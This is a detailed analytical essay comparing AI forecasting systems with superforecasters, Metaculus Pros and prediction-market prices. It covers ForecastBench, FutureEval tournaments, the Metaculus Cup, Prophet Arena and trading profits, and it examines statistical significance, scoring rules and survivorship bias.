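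The failure to find a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters could reflect the small human sample rather than equal skill. Dominus gives a 95% interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions, which implies a standard error of about 0.009. Since market questions make up half of the overall score, this alone gives any overall comparison with the superforecasters a standard error of about 0.004. A p-value of 0.41 corresponds to a superforecaster lead of about 0.23 standard errors. Even with no other source of error, the 95% interval for their overall lead over Cassi would run from about −0.007 to 0.009. Cassi could therefore be ahead, or the superforecasters could be ahead by more than half a year of AI progress, since the best AI systems had been improving by about 0.015 a year.

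To show that two forecasters are equally good, researchers would have to choose a difference in scores small enough to ignore, say 0.005, and check that the whole interval for the difference lies between -0.005 and 0.005. The 2024 round is too small for that. Extra AI forecasts wouldn't help, because much of the uncertainty comes from the 57 market questions that the superforecasters answered.

The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better, and noted that the intervals overlap substantially and that scores may shift as more questions resolve. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI had "probably" reached parity in the sense of being statistically indistinguishable. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was citing ForecastBench as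 an example of AI forecasters that "equal or beat top human performance", which is a stronger claim than the tests support.

Even an exact tie in scores would count against epistemic efficiency if Cassi's system and the superforecasters often disagreed. Nobody can measure how often they disagree, because they have never forecast the same questions.

### Why the superforecasters' score fell

The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts in between.

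These scores use the Brier Index, which the institute adopted in March because people find ordinary Brier scores hard to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

$$\text{Brier Index} = (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}) \times 100$$

A higher index is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50. Someone would score 70 by giving 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't. A score of 70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

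Kučinskas and colleagues originally claimed that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards people for stating their true beliefs. A reader pointed out that on a single question it depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who believes an event is 70% likely would do best on average by forecasting 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error. It did not affect the rankings, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

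The fall from 80.3 to 75.6 comes from the difficulty adjustment. Calculating the index involves taking a square root, but the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 is negative, so the institute first adds the average Brier score of market prices across all resolved market questions. Dominus calculated that this average rose by 36.9% between April and August, from about 0.056 to 0.077, because the questions in the pool had become harder. The superforecasters' score was therefore −0.017 + 0.056 = 0.039 in April, which gives an index of 80.3, and −0.017 + 0.077 = 0.060 in August, which gives 75.6.

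The institute adds the same amount to everybody's score, so this can't change who is ahead, but it does make gaps look smaller. The best AI system in April scored 75.8, which was 4.5 points behind the superforecasters. With August's harder pool, the same difference in accuracy would have been about 3.8 points.

The rest of the change came from a better AI system. On 10 August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the index, one point ahead of the superforecasters. It first passed them on 29 June, 50 days after the date in its name, so it seems to have been ahead from the day it became eligible for the leaderboard. But the lead is far too small to show that Cassi's system is better on market questions, because one point on the index is only about 0.005 in Brier score, and the 95% interval for the superforecasters' score is 0.034 wide.

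### Good Judgment's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in showing that superforecasters are hard to replace. But many of its objections are easy to check, and the institute accepts some of them.

Good Judgment objected to the frozen 2024 baseline in *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement. In an earlier post from April, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it objected to the extrapolation across different questions. The institute lists both problems among its caveats and says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The two sides disagree mainly about how prominent these caveats should be. The caveats matter because modest errors in the adjustment could easily be larger than the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters.

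Good Judgment is also right to be wary of the preliminary leaderboard. New entries appear there about ten days after they forecast, when few questions besides the one-week ones can have resolved, and none of the one-week questions are market questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this board, but by mid-April three had fallen below them. The institute says its own analysis suggests that the early results are fairly stable. Seventeen entries are stronger evidence than four, but they aren't independent, because some come from the same team and all are compared with the same human score. If the adjustment made the superforecasters look slightly worse than they are, all seventeen would benefit.

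Another complaint is that the 2024 study didn't let superforecasters work as they normally do. Good Judgment says they worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little updating, while its own projects typically use at least 16 superforecasters per question. "Largely alone" is an exaggeration, because the second half of the exercise let them read and discuss one another's forecasts. Adding people would probably help only a little. If individual superforecasters make independent errors of about 15 percentage points, going from 8 to 16 of them would improve the Brier score of their average by about 0.0014. Organised teams might gain more, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. Updating forecasts over several weeks would help as well, but the AI systems also submitted only one set per round and could have updated too.

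Good Judgment questions what the benchmark's two halves measure. Developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. This makes the AI forecasts a poorer guide to how the same systems would do on unfamiliar questions, though no less accurate. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often involve unusual, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, look a lot like dataset questions.

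Another concern is that models may be copying market prices. Good Judgment points to GPT-4.5's near-perfect correlation with those prices and says that nobody has checked whether newer systems forecast independently. The concern is reasonable, since Cassi's earlier system openly consulted prices, but copying alone could not have put Cassi's new system in first place. In August, submitting the price supplied with each question would have scored about 71, and submitting the latest price on the due date would have scored about 72, compared with Cassi's 76.6.

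Some superforecasters had also expected an AI to win by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". With hundreds of entries on the leaderboard, the top one has probably been somewhat lucky. But Cassi's systems had been near the top since January, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

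Good Judgment's position has shifted. In April it listed most of these flaws but still called the superforecasters' lead on market questions "striking", and described those questions as the closest to its clients' needs. That lead came from the same 2024 forecasts and the same extrapolation as the July result. If the method is too weak to show that AI has caught up, it also couldn't support much confidence in the size of the earlier lead. In July Good Judgment added that AI hadn't equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also said that Metaculus's Pros were beating bots "by a large margin", but that gap was no longer statistically significant in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

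The institute's plans for autumn 2026 included a new superforecaster round, updated dataset questions, and questions about ranges of values. Good Judgment worries that the results of another one-off round would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing competition with regular updates and questions chosen by real decision-makers. A competition like that would better test how useful superforecasters and AI systems are in practice. But even a single new round would remove the need to extrapolate if the superforecasters and the current AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. Researchers could also run a combination test on the results.

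## How do forecasting bots compare with professional forecasters on Metaculus?

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests in which bots and its paid Pros answer the same questions at the same time, which ForecastBench does not do. The Pros have outscored the bots in all six rounds with published results. But their lead shrank from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer, and chance could easily explain the last two leads.

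The contests are part of FutureEval, a benchmark that Metaculus launched in February 2026 and that took over its older AI Benchmarking tournaments. FutureEval also includes a leaderboard of language models that all run with the same simple, standard prompt. At the launch, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. The projection seems to be based on the leaderboard models. Developers' more elaborate bots got close to the Pros sooner.

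### Ten Pros against ten bots

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus released a question every two hours and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer it. It also gave a random third of the questions to ten Pros, who had three days for each one and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the bots couldn't copy them.

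The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half. Metaculus scored the forecasts in place when the question closed, so a Pro who answered on the first day and never updated was relying on older news than the bots.

The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't see. Choosing the ten that did best on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. Cassi's bot came sixth in the whole bot tournament but missed the team because only the questions the Pros didn't see counted towards selection. The Pros were also chosen for their record on earlier questions, but Metaculus selects them partly for explaining their reasoning clearly, so they aren't necessarily the ten most accurate forecasters on the site.

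On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. On a numeric question, it is the average of the members' probability distributions over the possible answers. So the system that has nearly caught up with the Pros combines ten bots from several developers.

Metaculus compares the teams using a head-to-head score. On each question it is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome}}{\text{probability the Pro team gave to it}}\right)$$

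and the result for a season is the average over all the shared questions. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

Suppose the bot team gives an event a 60% chance and the Pro team gives it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47, because they gave a higher probability to "no". If 75% is the true chance, the bots lose about 5 points on average, so an average of −20 is a large deficit.

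Like the Brier score, this score rewards forecasters for stating their true beliefs, but it penalizes confident mistakes more severely. If the bots give 1% to something that happens and the Pros give it 10%, the bots lose 230 points on that question. Over a season of 99 questions, that miss would lower their average by 2.3 points, which is more than the gap in spring 2026.

### From a clear defeat to a near tie

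The table gives the bot team's average score in each round. Metaculus reported all the intervals except the last, which is calculated from the summer result's p-value.

| Round | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Was the Pros' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
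| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes (p = 0.00001) |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No (p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | No (p = 0.935) |

The first four rounds are strong evidence that the bots of the time were not efficient relative to the Pros. Metaculus chose the Pros beforehand, and they kept beating the bots over separate periods, usually by more than luck could explain.

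During that year the bots made no visible progress against the Pros, even though language models were improving. Metaculus had a simple bot running GPT-4o that stayed nearly the same throughout. It came 4th of 55 bots in the first tournament, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which suggests that its competitors were getting better. (Ranks are a rough guide, and a similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up and down more erratically.)

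Metaculus offers two explanations for why the bot team still didn't catch up with the Pros. The 2025 tournaments added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which were difficult for the bots. The Pros may also have improved. They had access to better AI tools, although the ones Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped more. The human baseline on Metaculus can therefore change between tournaments, whereas the superforecasters' forecasts on ForecastBench have stayed fixed since 2024.

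The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 was almost 19 points, about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A change in the mix of questions explains little of it. Weighting the bots' 2025 scores on each type of question by the spring mix would raise their average only from −20.0 to −18.7. Better models probably explain much of the improvement. In a survey of bot makers, the ten best-placed respondents outside Metaculus all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and none of these models existed in mid-2025. The series has no Pro comparison for the second half of 2025, so it can't show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

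Metaculus's *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold also improves forecasts by as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only when the model is already among the best. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Metaculus's best simple bot, which searches for news and then runs a fixed prompt several times, fell from 2nd place in the second quarter of 2025 to 18th in spring 2026 as other developers' scaffolds improved.

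The spring result took months to become public; *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported it on 2 September. Metaculus's summary of research from April and May 2026 still described the Pros' lead as large in every season. Good Judgment's remark in July that the Pros were winning by a large margin therefore matched the published evidence, although the tournament whose result would make it out of date had already finished.

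The summer score of −0.26 is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. Wilson also found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784). Pooling them, with more weight on the more precise spring result, gives the bots an average of about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1.

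### Individuals and types of question

The Pros look stronger when everyone competes individually. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros ranked above every bot on the shared questions. In spring 2026, nine of the ten did, and two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, finished above the remaining Pro. In summer 2026, four Pros ranked above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

These rankings use a peer score, which compares each contestant with all the others instead of with one opposing team. In spring the ten Pros averaged 22.6 points per question and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5. The 95% interval for each contestant was usually at least 12 points wide, so the exact order means little. Metaculus also ranks contestants by total points, which puts bots that miss questions at a disadvantage. Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average but came 15th after answering only 71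 of the 99 questions. It may have been lucky in which questions it answered, and Metaculus uses totals partly to avoid rewarding that kind of luck.

The two teams almost tied, even though nearly every Pro beat every bot. The six members of the spring bot team that made the top twenty averaged about 18 points, well below the Pros. Combining forecasts must therefore have helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. A likely reason is that the Pros had already read one another's forecasts and arguments, so their remaining mistakes were similar, while the bots worked separately and made more varied mistakes that the median could cancel out.

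Most of the benefit came from combining just a few bots. Against the Pro team, the top bot alone scored −4.51 in spring, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to keep paying human forecasters. The headline score compares a team of bots with a team of Pros, so someone who buys forecasts from one bot should expect somewhat worse results than that score suggests. Hiring ten Pros for three days per question, however, costs far more than hiring one.

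The bots improved on every type of question between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026:

| Type of question | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.51 (63 questions) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.02 (9 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.47 (21 continuous questions) |

The last row is only weak evidence that bots are now better than Pros on numeric questions, because it covers just twenty-one questions and two features of the contest favour bots on them. First, Metaculus's system rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the permitted range, so bots aren't penalised for their very worst answers. Second, some bot makers have exploited questions whose answers must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. A bot can put all its probability on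 whole numbers, while a person using the website's controls has to spread some over the fractions in between, so the bot gets a better score even if it knows no more about Airbus. Metaculus converts such questions to a fairer format when it notices the problem.

In the spring results, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if each question were a fair coin toss. But the bots tended to win by larger margins, as we would expect if the Pros gave more extreme probabilities. A forecaster who does that can win most of the questions and still be the worse forecaster. Suppose the Pros give 95% to a long list of events and the bots give 90%. The Pros outscore the bots by about 5 points each time an event happens and trail by about 69 each time one doesn't. If 95% of the events happen, the Pros are ahead by about 1.7 points per question on average. If only 90%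 happen, they still win nine questions out of ten but are behind by about 2 points per question on average.

### How many questions would settle it?

The spring interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, or 3.62 points either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 1.82 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for the score on a single question. The 1.25-point gap is tiny compared with this variation between questions.

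Suppose the Pros really are better by one point per question. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tournament would need

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 18.2}{1}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}600$$

questions. Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take almost nine years, by which time both the bots and the Pros would have changed. With only 99 questions, the true gap has to be about 5 points before a tournament has an 80% chance of detecting it.

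A one-point gap isn't negligible. Bots that forecast 57% on questions where the true chance was 50% would lose, on average, one point per question to Pros who forecast 50%. Anyone who could reliably spot errors of that size could improve the bots' forecasts.

We can use the same 18-point spread to estimate how well an efficient bot team should have done. Efficient bots would gain, on average, from every disagreement with the Pros. When disagreements are moderate, the expected gain is about half the variance of the head-to-head score, measured before multiplying by 100. In spring that was 0.182²/2 ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7 points per question.

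So an efficient bot team should have scored about +1.7. If instead the Pros were efficient, meaning that the bots' forecasts added nothing to theirs, the expected score would have been about −1.7. If each team knew something the other didn't, the score should have been in between. The spring interval includes all of these scores. The actual score of −1.25 is closer to the one expected from efficient Pros, but this is weak evidence. A tournament would need more than 900 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true score of +1.7 from zero.

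This tie is too imprecise to count against efficiency, although an exact tie between forecasters who often disagree would. The bots and the Pros disagreed too little, over too few questions, for the score alone to show whether the Pros still knew something useful that the bots didn't. They probably disagreed more in the past, since the same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives a spread of about 42 points per question. As the bots' forecasts get closer to the Pros', the Pros have less to correct, but any remaining correction also becomes harder to detect.

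Even these figures may overstate how much a season can show, because they are calculated as if the questions were independent, when several may depend on the same war or the same company's plans. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions in the bot tournament but gives every question full weight in the Pro comparison. If many of the 99 questions in that comparison were related, they would provide less information than 99 independent questions.

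### The Metaculus Cup

Many of the best-known AI successes come from another contest, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions in which people and bots compete as individuals. Mantic, a British start-up, finished in the top ten in summer 2025 and fourth that autumn. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from Preseen came third.

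In summer 2026 an AI won for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, with the money going on computing power and data. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The summer questions included one on whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a particular ship, and one on the price of Brent crude oil.

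Astral Codex Ten interpreted the spring result as a "statistical dead heat" between humans and AIs. De Neufville was more cautious, even though he works with Preseen and so had reason to emphasize its third place. He compared such results to exhibition matches and said they didn't prove that AI forecasters were as good as humans.

The number of entrants makes a high finish look more impressive than it is. In spring 2026 more than a thousand people entered, but only 54 contestants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research. That put it in the top 3% of all entrants but below the middle of those 54. Another Metaculus bot came 23rd in autumn 2025, according to the same review, which put it in the top 5% overall but just below the middle of the regular participants.

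Luck also has a large effect over only fifty questions. In the spring bot tournament, the 95% intervals for the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide after almost 300 questions. With fifty questions and a similar spread of scores, they would be about 21 points wide. The ten bots' averages differed by less than 6 points, so a second Cup with the same contestants could easily have a different winner. Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only tournament at the time, which makes it less likely that his win was pure luck.

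The Cup gives bots several advantages that the comparison with the Pros does not. Contestants earn the most points by being closest to the right answer for the longest time, so they benefit from forecasting every question early and updating often. A bot can easily do this every day, but most people have jobs that limit their time. For example, a bot that earns 14 points on each of 50 questions finishes with 700 points, ahead of a more accurate person who earns 20 points on each of 30 questions and finishes with 600.

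In the Cup, bots may also be able to learn from the other contestants. Metaculus normally reveals the crowd's forecast on its main site some time after a question opens. If it does this in the Cup, both bots and humans can start from that forecast. In FutureEval, the bots never see the Pros' forecasts.

A bot is more likely to win when more bots enter. If the ten strongest contestants were equally good and five of them were bots, a bot would win half the time. This may be close to the real situation, since AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August, before it had finished.

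The human opponents also differ. People choose to enter the Cup, and they aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. A bot has to beat each of them individually to win, but in FutureEval the bots face the combined judgement of ten Pros, whom Metaculus selected for their records. An AI can therefore win the Cup even if bots haven't overtaken the Pros. The individual FutureEval rankings for the same summer fit this explanation, since four Pros finished above every bot.

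Neither contest tests long-range forecasts. The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, and FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by the end of May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. He may be right, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

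## Have AI forecasters beaten prediction-market prices?

Most AI forecasters haven't beaten market prices when they have to forecast every question they are given. On ForecastBench, the large majority of entries did worse than the market price, and only Cassi's system shows real signs of doing better. A few traders have still made money with AI forecasts, partly because a trader can choose which questions to bet on.

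A market price is usually harder to beat than one expert or a small panel. Traders can profit from its mistakes, so it draws on people who know different things, and it changes as soon as they learn something new. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study of Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Just before every Federal Reserve meeting from 2022 to June 2025, Kalshi's traders favoured the outcome that happened. A favourite counts as correct in that record whether traders gave it 55% or 99%. Because the favourites were always right, a forecaster could have beaten those prices only by giving the same outcome a higher probability.

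Beating the price would show that the market is not efficient relative to the AI, but not that the AI is efficient relative to the market. Suppose that whenever an AI says 80% and the contract costs 60 cents, the event happens 75% of the time. Someone who buys the contract makes 15 cents on average, so the AI's forecast contains information that the price doesn't. But the forecast is also 5 points too high in these cases, which anyone can identify by looking at the price. The AI's Brier score beats the price's by 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02. If the AI were efficient relative to the market, its lead would be the squared difference between the two forecasts, 0.2² = 0.04.

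### ForecastBench entries against the price

The broadest test is *The Copier Line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench's market questions. It is a forum post by a pseudonymous author, Dominus, who published the code, and it did not go through peer review. It covers 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions each. For each entry, it compares the Brier score with that of the market price on the same questions, then resamples the questions 2,000 times to see how much the result depends on which ones were included.

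Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

To allow for lucky results among so many entries, Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results it accepts. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/527, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. An entry that does well alone therefore needs a p-value below 0.0001, but the limit rises when many entries do well. Cassi's system had the smallest p-value, 0.004, and would have passed only if at least 42 other entries had also done very well. The superforecaster median was next at 0.017, and no other entry was below 0.035.

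With 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, so even a perfect entry would have failed the correction unless at least five others had matched it. The absence of any winner after correction is therefore less informative than it sounds. More resamples wouldn't have helped Cassi, though, because its p-value was well above the minimum.

Dominus argues that we can read the p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters without correction, because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom researchers recruited before any of the questions had resolved, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute highlighted Cassi's system in July because it was at the top of the leaderboard. The August test included the forecasts that had put it there, so any luck that helped Cassi reach the top would also have helped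 it in the test.

Before correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the price, which leaves 90 that might be about as good. As a rough estimate, if all 90 were exactly as good as the price and their results were independent, luck alone would give the best of them a p-value of 0.004 or less about 30% of the time. Cassi's system may well be better than the price, but it would have to repeat the result on new questions to show it.

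Dominus says that entries lost to the price they were "handed", but the test used a newer one. The price supplied with each question is ten days older than the due-date price that ForecastBench uses for scoring. On 3,175 questions where both are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entry that repeated the price it was given would trail the market by about 0.008, and over enough questions it could count as significantly worse. Against the older price, fewer entries would have failed, and Cassi's average lead of 0.022 would have been about 0.03.

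The analysis also compares entries directly with the older price, which would have earned 70.93 on the Brier Index if submitted unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored 70.93 or less, so about three-quarters would have done at least as well by repeating the price given in the question. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above that baseline, and Cassi scored 5.67 points above it.

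Many of these "market" prices also come from people with no money at stake. Manifold's traders use play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without any trading. These forecasts are probably easier to beat than the prices in a busy real-money market.

Even if Cassi's lead is real, Cassi's system may not be efficient relative to the market. If an efficient system had a lead of 0.022, the root-mean-square difference between its forecasts and the price would be about 15 percentage points (0.148² ≈ 0.022). If the difference for Cassi's forecasts is larger than that, the price contains information that Cassi's system is missing. Dominus doesn't report the difference, but the forecasts are public, so somebody could calculate it.

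### How much of the score comes from the price?

The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Including the price raised the score by a median of 15.66 index points, with improvements in 29 of the 30 runs.

Without the price, these models scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% to everything. With the price, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.93 for submitting it unchanged, so the models' adjustments made the price less accurate on average.

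The best systems probably gain less from seeing the price than the 15.66 points suggest. The baseline models lack the tools that outside developers give their systems, and the price may be the only recent information they have. A system with web search can learn some of the same things from the news, or find a newer price.

Some entries stayed very close to the market price. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99. One anonymous entry, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its questions. This doesn't prove copying, because about half the questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would be close to the market on most of those.

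### Live tests on Kalshi

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which tests models on events that people are betting on at Kalshi. A separate search agent collects news articles, and every model gets the same articles along with the latest prices and trading volumes. Each model then gives a probability for every contract. The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. The last column of the table shows the average amount that each dollar bet on the model's advice would have paid back.

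| Forecaster | Brier score | Money back per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.88 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 |

GPT-5's lead of 0.003 is smaller than the 0.006 margin of error on each score, so GPT-5 and the market are effectively tied. Because GPT-5 had seen the market price, it could have come close to the market's score just by repeating that price.

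None of these models would have made money under a rule that bets one dollar on every contract, on whichever side is better value according to the model's forecast. Even GPT-5 would have lost about 6 cents per dollar, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 to 10 cents. Kalshi's fees are part of the reason, since a bettor has to beat the price by enough to cover them. The rule is also a poor way to trade, because it bets even when the forecast is very close to the market price. A trader who bet only when GPT-5's forecast was far from the price might have done better.

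Well before an event, several leading models were more accurate than the market, but in the final hours the market was more accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute this to traders reacting faster to breaking news. They left forecasts from the last three hours out of the main results, since those mostly test who has the latest information. Bots that keep checking the news might not fall behind in this way.

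Sports made up 76% of the events and politics only 7%. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after weighting the categories more equally, but the evidence is still much stronger for sports than for wars or elections. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

Newer claims come mainly from developers. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* says the company's Foresight V3 model ranks first on Prophet Arena, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It also reports that an earlier model, Foresight-32B, scored 0.199 on 251 live Polymarket questions, against 0.207 for GPT-5, and made a profit in simulated trading. Ranking above other models doesn't show that a model has beaten the market price. A simulated profit is more relevant, but a simulation can easily assume that a trader could buy more contracts at the listed price than were for sale.

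### Interest-rate decisions

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. In this backtest, which had controls against leakage, the AI did about as well as the market. Good Judgment, an interested party, used the result in its case against ForecastBench, so its account needs some caution. But Harford (2026), a Financial Times columnist who doesn't sell forecasts, reaches the same conclusion in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* On whether AI beats the market at forecasting rate decisions, he writes, "No, although they're no worse."

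The test can't show much more than a rough tie. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so that period included only about 14 decisions, and traders are often fairly sure of the result beforehand.

The tie is also unsurprising because the system used market prices. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanation for its April 2026 forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Its forecast a week before the September 2025 meeting started from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. Other systems also use market prices. FutureSearch's (2026) first argument for expecting no change in the Fed's July 2026 decision was that futures markets implied an 82% to 90% chance of it. Using the price is a sensible way to forecast, but a system that stays close to it will match the market whether or not its own analysis of monetary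 policy is sound.

Superforecasters seem to have beaten the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes Joel Suss, a data journalist at the Financial Times, who found that they had beaten futures markets in 2023 and 2024 and were still doing so in 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, also citing Financial Times figures, puts their advantage at 30% on average in 2024–2025. If that advantage is real, an AI that only matches the market is not efficient relative to superforecasters on this subject. However, the study of Kalshi found that its prices were somewhat better than futures prices, so superforecasters may not have beaten the best price available.

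Good Judgment's main example is a single Fed meeting, which is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%. The Fed did cut, so a forecast of 100% has a Brier score of 0 and one of 92% has a score of 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut, the 100% forecast would have scored 0.154 worse than the 92% forecast, enough to cancel the gains from 24 such successes. The 100% forecast was therefore better on average only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%, which one cut can't establish.

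Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung to imply that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment says an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist such a swing. That is a fair worry about the system in this test, but it goes too far as a claim about AI forecasters in general, because a program can use market prices and still predict that traders are overreacting.

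### Trading profits

Profits on real trades seem like better evidence, because beating prices in practice requires someone else to lose money. The Hindustan Times reports two cases from Kalshi, though press reports are not audited accounts. FutureSearch bets where its AI's forecasts differ from market prices, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and early September. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, identifies him as co-founder Theo Summer.

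The 6% gain is weak evidence on its own. If FutureSearch had made 100 separate $1,000 bets at even odds, it would have gained $6,000 by winning 53 and losing 47. Someone choosing by coin toss would do at least that well about 31% of the time. The real bets were surely different, and the same gain from many smaller bets would be less likely to be luck, but we would need the individual trades to judge. Astral Codex Ten reports a larger claim by FutureSearch, that it was beating the stock market by 25% and prediction markets by similar margins, but acknowledges that this could be luck.

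Luck is a much less likely explanation for the $1.94 million. The developer multiplied his money by about 55,000, an average gain of about 5% a day for seven months. If every price were exactly right, no betting strategy could change a trader's expected wealth, so an account that started with $35 would have at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of reaching $1.94 million. Trading fees would lower that chance further.

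But nobody picked this account in advance. We heard about it because it did so well, and we don't hear about the people who lost their $35 with similar programs. This survivorship bias can be large on an exchange with many customers. If a million people each bet recklessly with $35 at fair prices, we could expect up to 18 of them to reach $1.94 million. Very few people bet like that, though, and an account that makes hundreds of smaller bets a week is much less likely to get there by luck, so the developer probably did find many prices that were wrong.

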